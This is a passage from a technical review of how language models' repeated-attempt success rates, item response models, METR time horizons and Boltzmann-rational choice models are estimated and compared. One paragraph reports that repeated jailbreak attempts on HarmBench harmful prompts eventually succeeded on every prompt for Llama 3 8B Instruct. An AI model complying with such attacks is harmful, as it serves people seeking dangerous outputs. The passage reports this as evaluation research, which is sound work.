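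| System | Benchmark | Accuracy | Between-item share | Chance that two attempts disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GAIA, Level 3 | 6.6% | 0.30 | 9% |
| GPT-5 | GAIA, Level 3 | 44.2% | 0.63 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | FRAMES | 63.5% | 0.74 | 13% |
| GPT-5 | FRAMES | 77.3% | 0.50 | 18% |

The strictest single-noise-scale model predicts a between-item share of zero when all items have the same number of options, and these shares are far from zero. But the share is a poor measure of consistency. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret GPT-5's higher share on GAIA Level 3 as a gain in consistency, although two GPT-5 attempts at the same question disagreed about twice as often as two GPT-4o attempts. GPT-4o's attempts agreed more often because they nearly always failed. Some of the variation came from outside the models being tested, since a timeout after 120 seconds counted as a failure and another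 language model graded the answers.

With few attempts per item, the estimated split between within-item and between-item variance needs a correction. Even if every item had a true success rate of 50%, the success rates observed after five attempts would have a variance of 0.05. Wang corrects for this by subtracting the within-item variance divided by the number of attempts. In a test on MATH500 with five answers per question, omitting the correction gave errors of about 70% in the estimated data noise between two language models, even with 2,000 resampled questions. Mustahsan and colleagues did not apply the correction, which probably explains most of the fall in GPT-4o's between-item share of variance on Level 3, from 0.43 with two attempts to 0.30 with 64.

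If the only goal is to measure accuracy, repeated attempts are a poor use of a fixed number of answers. Adding items reduces the error from variation between items and from variation between attempts at the same item, while adding attempts reduces only the second. If the variance between items is five times the variance within them, 100 items with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten items with 40 attempts each.

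### How the share of solved items grows

If a model answers an item correctly with probability $p$, then $k$ independent attempts include at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Each attempt raises this probability by less than the one before, and further attempts at an easy item soon become redundant. For a given average accuracy, the expected share of items solved at least once is therefore highest when all items have the same success rate.

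*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this growth on five sets of maths and programming tasks, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Three of its results appear below, alongside the share of problems that would have been solved if every problem had the same success rate.

| Language model | Benchmark | Solved, one attempt | Attempts | Solved at least once | With equal rates |
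|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 250 | 56% | over 99.9% |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 10,000 | 57% | over 99.9% |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 10,000 | 7.1% | 86% |

The assumption of equal success rates is clearly wrong for all three. Language models could solve many of the problems they failed on the first attempt. On MATH, however, some of these successes may be lucky final answers, because the researchers did not require correct working. Repeated failure also does not prove that a model will never solve a problem. All eight Pythia models failed every CodeContests problem 10,000 times, but a model with a 0.03% success rate on a problem would still fail all 10,000 attempts about 5% of the time.

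Brown and colleagues found that the logarithm of the share solved often follows a power law in the number of attempts. This was puzzling, because the chance of failing every attempt at a given item, $(1-p)^k$, falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the power law to differences between items. Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of failing all $k$ attempts is then

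$$\int_0^1(1-p)^k\,dp=\frac{1}{k+1}$$

so ten attempts leave 9% of the items unsolved and 100 attempts leave 1%. The easier items drop out first, and the remaining ones have lower and lower success rates. More generally, the unsolved share falls as $k^{-b}$ if the density of success rates near zero is proportional to $p^{\,b-1}$, and under mild conditions only then.

The measured rates mostly had this shape, both for Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and for attempts to make AI systems comply with 159 harmful prompts from HarmBench. Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned was one exception, because attacks on it eventually succeeded on every prompt. No group of prompts had success rates near zero, so the share of prompts with no successful attack fell faster than a power law.

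An item response model can produce a long tail of very low success rates if difficulties are high, and a Boltzmann-rational model can do so if utility gaps are small and there are very many wrong answers. On a four-option question, however, a Boltzmann-rational model with a positive utility gap gives a success rate of at least 25%, so it predicts that ten attempts will solve at least 94% of such questions.

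More recently, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reported both extremes in one small reasoning model, R1-1.5B. When adding three-digit numbers in base 7, the model got 8% right on one attempt and solved 98% of the problems within 32 attempts, so its errors were mostly slips. The 8% is probably a slight underestimate, because an 8% success rate on every problem would lead to only 93% being solved within 32 attempts, and rates that varied around the same average would lead to fewer. The model solved none of the base-7 multiplications of numbers with seven or more digits in 32 attempts, and those errors look like inability.

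Many cases fall between these extremes. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports on 148 cases that were still ambiguous after four attempts. After four more attempts, 55 still had between three and five successes out of eight. The researchers had chosen the cases for their mixed results, so the four new attempts are better evidence. In those attempts, 58% of the cases again had both successes and failures. The expected figure would be 88% if every case had a true success rate of 50%.

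### Item response models for repeated answers

An item response model can use repeated attempts with one small change. If language model $i$ succeeds on $k_{ij}$ of $n$ independent attempts at item $j$, the analyst replaces the single right or wrong answer with a binomial count:

$$k_{ij}\sim\mathrm{Binomial}\Big(n,\;\sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big)\Big)$$

The number of correct answers in $n$ attempts contains all the information the attempts provide about the success rate, and each cell has $n$ times the Fisher information of one answer. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) fitted the 1PL to such counts in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, with nine language models and 40 attempts per cell.

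We cannot tell from a single answer whether a result reflects random variation or a poor fit between the 1PL and a particular cell. Suppose the 1PL predicts a 50% success rate for one cell, meaning one language model on one item. One right answer would be unremarkable, but 38 right answers out of 40 would be 5.7 standard deviations above the expected 20, so the 1PL must be wrong about that cell. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses binomial counts for a broader check. It fits each item's success rates once without restrictions and once requiring that they never fall as overall performance rises, then compares the two likelihoods.

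Repeated attempts do not replace additional language models. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, the standard error of an item's discrimination would be about 0.88 with nine language models answering once each. Forty attempts each would reduce it to 0.14 if every language model followed the item's curve exactly. If some deviate from it, further attempts only measure those deviations more precisely, and the true uncertainty remains closer to that of a sample of nine.

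The same caution applies to a simulation in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026). The paper's Beta-IRT model fits success rates directly, using a Beta distribution around the usual IRT curve. It calibrated items reliably with as few as two simulated language models, 30 to 60 times fewer than a model fitted to single answers needed. But the simulated success rates had a random error of only 0.01, which would take 2,500 attempts to achieve on an item with a 50% success rate. All the simulated language models also followed the assumed curves.

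Truong and colleagues then used the fitted success rates to predict how the share of questions solved grows with the number of attempts, for 12 language models and 120 questions. These predictions need data from repeated attempts at the same question. An item response model fitted to single answers may give a language model a 50% chance of solving a question because half of the similar language models always solve it and the rest never do. Treating that 50% as the chance on each attempt would predict near-certain success after ten attempts, even for a language model that never solves the question.

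Repeated attempts also allow a direct comparison of the 1PL with a single-noise-scale model with unequal utility gaps. Suppose language model A solves one four-option item 90% of the time and a second 50% of the time, and language model B solves the first item 50% of the time. The 1PL requires the two language models' log-odds of success to differ by the same amount on both items, so B should solve the second item 10% of the time. The single-noise-scale model has one $\beta$ per language model and one gap per item, so the ratio of the language models' log-odds above chance must be the same on both items, and B should solve the second item 32% of the time. Forty attempts by each language model on each item would usually be enough to distinguish these predictions, and the test does not require knowing the gaps in advance. None of these studies made the comparison.

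### Answer probabilities in place of attempts

For multiple-choice questions, an evaluator can sometimes get a success rate without repeated sampling. If a language model must name an option immediately and chooses only among those listed, the probability it assigns to the correct option is the share of right answers it would give over many attempts at temperature 1. This does not work directly for language models that reason before answering, because the probability of the final answer depends on the text before it. Some companies also do not provide these probabilities.

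Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, combined answer probabilities with ordinary right or wrong answers in one 2PL. For a probability $q$ and a predicted success rate $\mu$, their method maximises the sum of

$$q\ln\mu+(1-q)\ln(1-\mu)$$

over all cells. With $q$ equal to 0 or 1, this is the usual log-likelihood of a single answer. The method assumes that both kinds of data have the same expected value for a given language model and item.

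The analysis covers MMLU, which has 14,042 four-option questions in 57 subjects, with a separate fit for each subject. Of the 6,544 language model entries, 6,465 had only probabilities, 57 had only answers scored right or wrong, and 22 had both. For those 22, the typical standard error of ability, treating the item parameters as known, was 0.126 using probabilities and 0.502 using scored answers. One probability therefore gave about as much information about ability as 16 single answers. Using both kinds of data gave a standard error of 0.175, higher than with probabilities alone, because the method gives a noisy single answer the same weight as a precise probability.

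The assumption of equal expected values did not hold well. Ability estimates tended to be higher when they were based on right-or-wrong answers at temperature zero than when they were based on probabilities. Much of the difference disappeared when Takayama and Shimizu counted an answer as right whenever the correct option had the highest probability. For example, a language model that assigns the correct option a probability of 60% on every item has an average probability of 0.6 but an accuracy of 100% at temperature zero.

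The estimated discrimination was zero for 3,697 questions (26%). The method does not allow negative discrimination, so these may include questions on which stronger language models did worse. Average discrimination was about 12 times higher for high school government and politics than for high school mathematics, where the questions were much harder for these language models. This agrees with the single-noise-scale prediction that harder items have flatter curves. However, the 2PL has no guessing floor, so it may also give flat curves to maths questions on which most language models were close to guessing.

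### Sampling temperature

Lowering the sampling temperature, which is a different parameter from $\beta$, can move variance from within items to between them. Wang compared temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8 on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. At 0.2, data noise (variance between items) was larger and prediction noise (variance within items) was smaller than at 0.8, but the total was about the same.

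Repeated answers at temperature zero are nearly always identical, so their agreement does not show how close the language model was to answering differently. If a model that answers immediately assigns a probability of 51% to the correct option and 49% to a wrong one, it is right every time at temperature zero and about half the time at temperature 1. A slight change to the prompt could make it wrong every time at temperature zero. Wang calls low temperatures and fixed random seeds "brittle" ways to reduce noise, since they work only for exactly the same language model. The underlying probabilities can also change between identical requests. Takayama and Shimizu cite an experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo returned different probabilities at temperature zero with a fixed seed.

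Results at temperature zero can also be a poor guide to performance at other temperatures. Hariri and colleagues ranked language models from one sampled answer per question, using one temperature-zero answer per question as prior evidence. Adding this evidence reduced the variance of the rankings by 16% to 52%. But when they pooled all four sets of maths problems, it lowered agreement with the 80-answer ranking from 0.865 to 0.786, because temperature-zero and sampled answers sometimes favoured different models.

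### Reasoning and repeated wrong answers

Reasoning models usually make fewer errors than other language models, but they are also trained differently, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning. Each model answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times in each mode. On average, reasoning reduced the share of problems that a model got wrong more than half the time from 37% to 14%.

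The remaining errors became more alike. The chance that two wrong answers to the same problem were identical rose in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on MATH-500. Harder problems do not explain this increase, because it also appeared in all nine comparisons limited to problems the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

If all the wrong options were equally attractive, two wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, they matched 61% to 65% of the time without reasoning and 74% to 77% with it. A preference for certain answer positions may account for part of this, but the matching is still evidence against versions of the Boltzmann-rational model that treat all wrong options as equally bad. In a version where some wrong options are better than others, a higher $\beta$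 could explain both effects of reasoning, because it moves choices towards the best option and the remaining errors towards the best wrong one. Althoubi did not fit such a model.

Majority voting is a harder test for that explanation. If the correct option has the highest utility and $\beta$ is positive, it will be the most common answer, so taking the most frequent of many answers should improve accuracy on every multiple-choice item. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Bahuguna in which voting lowered accuracy on 57% of GPQA Diamond problems for one language model and 66% for another. On those problems, the language models usually chose a wrong option over the right one, which no positive $\beta$ can produce if the answer key defines utility.

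## Tasks whose difficulty is measured in human working time

Item response models estimate each item's difficulty from the language models' answers. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, instead times skilled people on the same tasks. These times provide information about each task from outside the response table, which a model with a single noise scale and unequal utility gaps requires.

### METR's time-horizon model

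The tasks are mostly problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score as pass or fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times professionals took to complete it. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time from a quality check. METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January. By METR's count, 31 of the tasks take people at least eight hours, up from 14.

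METR fits a separate success curve to each language model's results:

$$P(X_{ij}=1)=\sigma\big(s_i(\ln h_i-\ln t_j)\big)$$

Here $t_j$ is the human time for task $j$, $h_i$ is the language model's time horizon, and $s_i$ is its slope. (METR writes $\beta$ for the slope, but it is not the rationality parameter.) When a task's human time equals $h_i$, the predicted chance of success is one half, so $h_i$ is called the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts 80% success:

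$$t_{80}=h_i\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/s_i}$$

A language model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes if its slope is 0.6, 30 minutes if it is 1, and one hour if it is 2. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Like the 1PL, METR's model subtracts a difficulty, $\ln t_j$, from an ability, $\ln h_i$. But METR sets the difficulties without using the language models' answers, so the fit has no parameters for individual tasks. The slope varies by language model, not by item as in the 2PL. It resembles a rationality parameter in that it controls how sharply success responds to task length, but each language model also has its own horizon, so the fit has two numbers per language model instead of one.

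METR's results for GPT-5 show that success varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, and of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on each of these tasks, six independent attempts at a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. Factors other than human time therefore account for much of what makes these tasks easy or hard for GPT-5.

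### One slope for all language models

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (Barry, 2026), a research note for METR, compared the standard curve with 11 alternatives. The data covered about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each language model typically made eight attempts at each task. To test a curve, Barry removed one language model's attempts at a whole family, refitted the curve and predicted the missing results. Removing single tasks would have made the test too easy, because the language model's results on near-identical tasks would have stayed in the data.

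A logistic curve with one slope for all language models had the lowest squared error and the lowest log loss. Barry had first tried shrinking the models' separate slopes towards their average, and predictions kept improving as the shrinkage increased towards its limit, where all models share one slope.

This test left other language models' attempts at the same family in the data, which could have influenced the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, avoided the problem by holding out entire families for all 26 language models at once. The shared slope still beat separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures of prediction error.

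These results give little support to using slope to compare how reliable language models are, at least with a task suite of this size. They do not show that all language models have exactly the same slope. Even if the true slopes differ a little, fitting them separately could give worse predictions, because each slope has to be estimated from a single model's results on a few dozen families.

They also do not conflict with the evidence that items differ in discrimination, because METR's slope describes how one language model's success varies across tasks, while discrimination is a property of a single task. Suppose two one-hour tasks have the same difficulty but discriminations of 2 and 0.5. Averaged over the two tasks, a language model one unit above that difficulty succeeds 75% of the time, and a language model one unit below it succeeds 25% of the time. METR's curve follows these averages.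 If tasks of every length include a similar mix of discriminations, every language model will have the same slope even though the tasks differ in discrimination. Barry lists task-specific discriminations among the changes that the note did not test.

The shared slope also has a bearing on Boltzmann-rational models, because it leaves one fitted number per language model and none per task. Suppose the utility gap falls as a power of human time, $\Delta_j=t_j^{-\gamma}$, and every task has $K$ equally bad wrong answers. The Boltzmann formula then gives

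$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\beta_i t_j^{-\gamma}-\ln K=\ln K\left[\left(\frac{h_i}{t_j}\right)^{\gamma}-1\right]$$

where $h_i$ is again the length at which the language model succeeds half the time. All language models have the same curve, shifted along the axis of log time. If $K$ grows and $\gamma$ shrinks while $\gamma\ln K$ stays equal to $s$, the right-hand side approaches $s\ln(h_i/t_j)$, which is METR's formula with a shared slope.

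With a million wrong answers and a slope of 0.84, the two formulas already give similar predictions. On a task one hundredth as long as the horizon, the Boltzmann version predicts 98.9% success and the logistic version 98.0%. On a task ten times as long as the horizon, they predict 14% and 13%. The shared slope's good performance therefore also indirectly supports one rationality parameter per language model. This support is limited because nobody measured the payoffs of these tasks, and the power law that makes the two formulas agree is an assumption. Neither Barry nor Nguyen and Fithian fitted a Boltzmann-rational model.

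### Where human time and difficulty diverge

METR assumes that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible rising curve, the same for all language models, and kept the shared slope. Predictions for held-out families improved on all 12 measures, although the difference was indistinguishable from zero for most individual language models.

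The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that half-hour tasks were, on average, only slightly harder for language models than two-minute ones. An increase in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore represents less progress than one from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold. Much of the improvement in prediction came from language models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Barry had also tried flexible curves, fitting one to each language model separately, but they did no better than the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian think the separate fitting is probably the reason.

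Another version of Nguyen and Fithian's model gives each task its own difficulty. It predicts the average difficulty from human working time, then lets each family of tasks, and each task within a family, be harder or easier than that average. All language models share a slope, so Nguyen and Fithian describe this version as a kind of 1PL. It also beat METR's formula with a shared slope on all 12 measures.

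This model has no answers to learn from when a task family is new, so it has to predict the family's difficulty from human time alone. Its predictions for held-out families improved because it converted time into difficulty better and its estimates allowed for differences between tasks of the same length.

Repeated attempts show the remaining differences more directly. If attempts were independent and succeeded at the rate predicted by the shared-slope curve, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one language model at one task would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Some of this excess comes from tasks that are unusually hard or easy for all language models, which a difficulty parameter can describe. Nguyen and Fithian also needed a parameter for correlation within each set of attempts, because ability and difficulty did not fully explain the agreement.

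Their model also estimates an ability for each language model without converting difficulty back into minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.996. The time horizons derived from their model matched less closely. METR's horizons are thus very close to a 1PL ability scale labeled in minutes and hours. They can still be used to compare language models where the labels are inaccurate, as the labels seem to be between 2 and 30 minutes.

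### Failures on short tasks and errors in task lengths

A steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but language models sometimes fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the language model succeeds 90% of the time, the expected log loss is 0.69 nats per attempt, about the same as for a prediction of 50%. A prediction of 90% would have a loss of 0.33. A few such failures can therefore make the whole fitted curve shallower. This usually lowers the 80% horizon and, for a language model near the top of the task range, raises the 50% horizon.

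Barry demonstrated the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. Changing all its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes reduced its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve. The same change had no large effect on the 50% horizons of other language models.

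One remedy is to cap predicted success at 99.5%, which is a fixed version of the ceiling in the 4PL. Others include curves with thicker tails and local averages of the observed success rates. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. METR's software had also been penalising steep slopes by mistake, which made slopes too shallow. METR corrected this on March 3, 2026, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent language models by up to 20%.

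The choice of tasks matters at least as much. Without METR's 34 public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the change comes from a few AI research tasks on which the model did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry considers the results legitimate. METR's confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks and often extend by a factor of two in each direction.

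The intervals do not account for the large errors in the human times. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of about four. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR relies on expert estimates for 29% of its tasks. The longest listed times are especially likely to be too long, because overestimating a task's length moves it up the list. If a task listed at ten hours really takes four, success on it makes a language model's horizon look longer than it is.

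To estimate this bias, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the uncorrected values are calculated from the percentage changes that Barry reports.

| Success curve | 50% horizon, uncorrected | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon, uncorrected | 80% horizon, corrected |
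|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slopes | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Separate slopes, 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Shared slope | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |

The correction changes the shared-slope estimates least and brings all three 50% horizons close together. Random errors in task length mix short and long tasks, which flattens the curve. A language model at the edge of the task range has little other data to correct its own slope, whereas a shared slope draws on every language model's results. Barry warns against relying on the exact figures, because adding a comparable amount of error sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Capping all task lengths at eight hours reduced the 50% horizons of recent language models by only 10% to 15%.

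Other errors in the human times have the opposite effect. METR averages only successful attempts, so the attempts of people who gave up on a hard task do not increase its estimated length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If the errors multiply all task lengths by about the same factor, they shift every horizon without changing the growth rate.

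METR has since extended the task range. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the new measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times. Longer tasks should help constrain the far end of the curves, but they are expensive to time. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had warned that difficulty might not keep rising linearly with log time beyond the range of the existing tasks.

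### Average tasks and random tasks of the same length

If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean either an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of average difficulty or an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task drawn at random.

Suppose a language model has an 80% chance of success (a log-odds of 1.39) on the average task of some length. If half the tasks of that length are 3 units easier on the log-odds scale and half are 3 units harder, the model succeeds on 99% of the easy ones and 17% of the hard ones, so its success rate on a random task is only 58%. The gain on the easy tasks is smaller than the loss on the hard ones because success was already likely and cannot exceed 100%. When the success rate on the average task is 50%, the gains and losses cancel, so the 50% horizon is the same whether it is defined by the average task or by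 a random one.

The effect on the 80% horizon can be large. In this example, the average task must have log-odds of success of 3.41 for a random task to have an 80% chance of success. If the 50% horizon is two hours and the average-task slope is 1, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes for the average task and about four minutes for a random one.

In the LessWrong post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) applied this distinction to METR's data by fitting a Bayesian 2PL model in which a task's expected difficulty rises with log human time, but each task can be harder or easier than expected. A sizeable share of tasks were as hard as typical tasks that take humans 22 times as long.

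For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated an 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen tasks. METR's estimate was about 15 minutes. Moss argued that randomly chosen tasks matter more in practice, and concluded that METR had overstated 80% horizons by roughly an order of magnitude because its method estimated them for tasks of average difficulty.

A METR researcher disputed that description in the comments. METR's curve for one-hour tasks uses every attempt at every task of about that length, including the unusually hard ones, and METR never calculates an average difficulty for each task length. Its method is therefore closer to the random-task definition. A statistician who works with METR agreed, adding that differences between tasks show up as a flatter logistic curve. Moss withdrew the claim that METR's horizons describe tasks of average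 difficulty, but doubted that they properly described random tasks either, since METR does not average over a distribution of difficulties.

METR's side has the stronger argument. If the curve has the right shape, a regression of success on task length directly estimates the average success rate at each length, without a separate step to average over difficulties. Barry's results allow a rough check of the shape. For Claude Opus 4.6, a local regression that follows the observed success rates gives an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, compared with about 70 minutes for METR's standard curve. Both figures are calculated from the published corrections. A tenfold overstatement should have produced a much larger difference.

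The statistician had also built a Bayesian model of METR's data that defined the 80% horizon by success on random tasks, as Moss recommended. But for recent language models, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, rather than a tenth as long. Its 50% horizons were often somewhat longer too, and most of the differences were within the margins of uncertainty.

The two Bayesian models treat inaccurate task lengths differently. If an expert estimates that a task takes ten minutes but it takes an hour, it will be surprisingly hard for language models compared with other ten-minute tasks. Moss's model counts this as a difference in difficulty between tasks of equal length, which lowers the success rate on a random task. The statistician handled tasks with estimated times separately and calculated horizons only from tasks that people had completed. Moss accepted that this could explain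 the disagreement.

Moss also used the same spread of difficulties for tasks of all lengths, so poor estimates for long tasks could lower the predicted success rates on short ones. Moss estimated that people had been timed on only about five of the 30 longest tasks. Timing people on more of the long tasks would help show how much of the spread is real.

### Predicting human time from language models' answers

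*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) reverses METR's procedure by first estimating difficulty from language models' results and then using it to predict how long the tasks take people. It fits one 2PL model to five benchmarks: METR's original 170 tasks, the software problems of SWE-bench Verified, the machine learning competitions of MLE-bench, the professional tasks of GDPval, and the security challenges of Cybench. Only 51% of the cells in the response table have a result.

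For METR's tasks, a straight line relating log human time to fitted difficulty had an $R^2$ of 0.81, so human time accounts for most of the variation in difficulty across the suite. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. However, the tasks take from a few seconds to many hours, and a high $R^2$ is easier to achieve over such a wide range. A line can also fit well overall and still miss a flat stretch like the one between 2 and 30 minutes.

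Liu and colleagues used the line to predict human times on other benchmarks. On Cybench, where the recorded time is how long the first person or team took to solve a challenge, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time. The $R^2$ was only 0.45, and the test left out challenges that no language model had solved. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions matched annotators' time categories better than estimates by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did.

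BRIDGE also did better than predictions based on each task's raw success rate. This is not strong evidence that tasks differ in discrimination, because different language models attempted different benchmarks, so a task's raw success rate partly reflects which models attempted it. A 1PL model would also correct for this, but Liu and colleagues did not test one.

The fitted discriminations differed widely between benchmarks, averaging 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval. The figure for METR's tasks is probably inflated because BRIDGE combines repeated attempts into a single result, counting a task as solved if at least half of the attempts succeeded. This makes success look more predictable than it is. With eight attempts, a language model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would be counted as solving the task 64% of the time, and one with an 80% chance, 99% of the time. For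 GDPval, a language model graded the work without seeing expert answers, so grading errors may account for some of the low discrimination.

BRIDGE's 80% horizons should also be interpreted differently from METR's. The best recent language models had horizons of roughly two hours at 50% success and 40 minutes at 80%. Liu and colleagues plotted success against the human time predicted from difficulty rather than measured human time. Two tasks with the same predicted time therefore have the same fitted difficulty by construction, even if one takes people ten minutes and the other an hour. As a result, the 80% horizon does not account for differences in difficulty between tasks of equal measured length, and it probably overstates how well a language model would do on a random task of that length.

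BRIDGE estimates that the 50% horizon doubles about every six months, compared with seven months in METR's original study. The two estimates are similar but only partly independent, because BRIDGE used METR's human times to set its scale. But the results for many of the newest language models came from the other benchmarks, so BRIDGE did not simply refit METR's data.

Human time may be a poor measure of difficulty outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time and AI success had a low correlation on video-understanding tasks. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. For such tasks, an analyst would need either another external measure of difficulty or item parameters fitted to the language models' answers.

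## Choices and games whose payoffs are known

The experimenter sets the payoffs in a lottery or an economic game, so β can be measured per dollar, which a benchmark's answer key does not allow. But payoffs are not utilities. A chooser may dislike risk, care about the other player or misjudge what that player will do, and an analyst who leaves these out will count their effects as noise.

### Estimating β from lotteries and games

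Suppose a language model chooses between two sums of money, one of them $1 larger, and takes the larger sum 73% of the time. The Boltzmann formula then gives β = 1 per dollar, which predicts that the model will take the larger sum 88% of the time when the difference is $2 and 95% of the time when it is $3. If the model took the larger sum 73% of the time whatever the difference, no single β per dollar would fit. For risky options, the analyst also has to assume how utility depends on the possible payoffs. This usually adds a coefficient for risk aversion, which has to be estimated from the same choices as β.

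In a game, the value of an option also depends on what the other players do. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium (QRE), published in 1995, assumes that all players are Boltzmann-rational and correctly anticipate how often the others choose each option. If option $a$ has an expected payoff of $U_i(a,P_{-i})$ for player $i$ when the others choose with probabilities $P_{-i}$, then

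$$P_i(a)=\frac{\exp\big(\lambda\,U_i(a,P_{-i})\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\lambda\,U_i(a',P_{-i})\big)}$$

where λ is the game theorists' symbol for β. An equilibrium is a set of probabilities that satisfies this equation for every player at once. As λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Analysts usually estimate λ by maximum likelihood. Some skip the equilibrium calculation and assume what the player believes about the opponent. This is simpler, but an error in that assumption changes the estimate of λ.

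### Portfolio choices with a constant scale

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 language models choose between two investments, each described by its expected return $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in percent. The language model answered with a single token, A or B. The researchers assumed that an investment has utility

$$V=\mu-\rho\,(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

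where $\rho$ measures risk aversion. They also assumed that the difference between the language model's scores for the two tokens is $\kappa$ times the difference in $V$, with the same $\kappa$ for every pair of investments.

The whole answer here is a single token, so β is $\kappa/T$, where $T$ is the sampling temperature, and halving $T$ doubles β. Normally β and $T$ are separate parameters.

All 12 language models were risk-averse, and $\rho$ varied by a factor of nearly four. The scale varied far more, from 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B to 1.482 for Gemma 4 31B. If one investment is worth one percentage point more than another after adjusting for risk, Gemma chooses it 81% of the time at temperature 1, and Llama 51%.

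The researchers read the token scores of the seven open-weight language models directly. One $\kappa$ and one $\rho$ per language model explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the score differences, so a constant scale is a good approximation for pairs of investments described in the same words.

It was a much worse approximation when the set of options changed. Buchanan and Foster added a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two, which is close to the test that Pitis proposed for the Boltzmann formula. The odds between the original two should have stayed the same. On an index where 1 means no change, the average score was 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.12 would mean a change in log-odds of about 2.7, enough to raise the probability of choosing one of the original investments over the other from 50% to 94%.

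The order of the options also affected choices. Every value of β predicts an even split between identical investments, but GPT-4o chose one of the two labels over 99% of the time on average. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel this effect. Without that correction, an analyst could mistake a bias toward the letter A for a difference in utility.

### Whether one β fits every prize

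In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) varied the prizes in asymmetric matching pennies. The table shows what Row and Column earn, in multiples of a base prize $u$.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | Row $k$, Column 1 | Row 1, Column 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | Row 1, Column 2 | Row 2, Column 1 |

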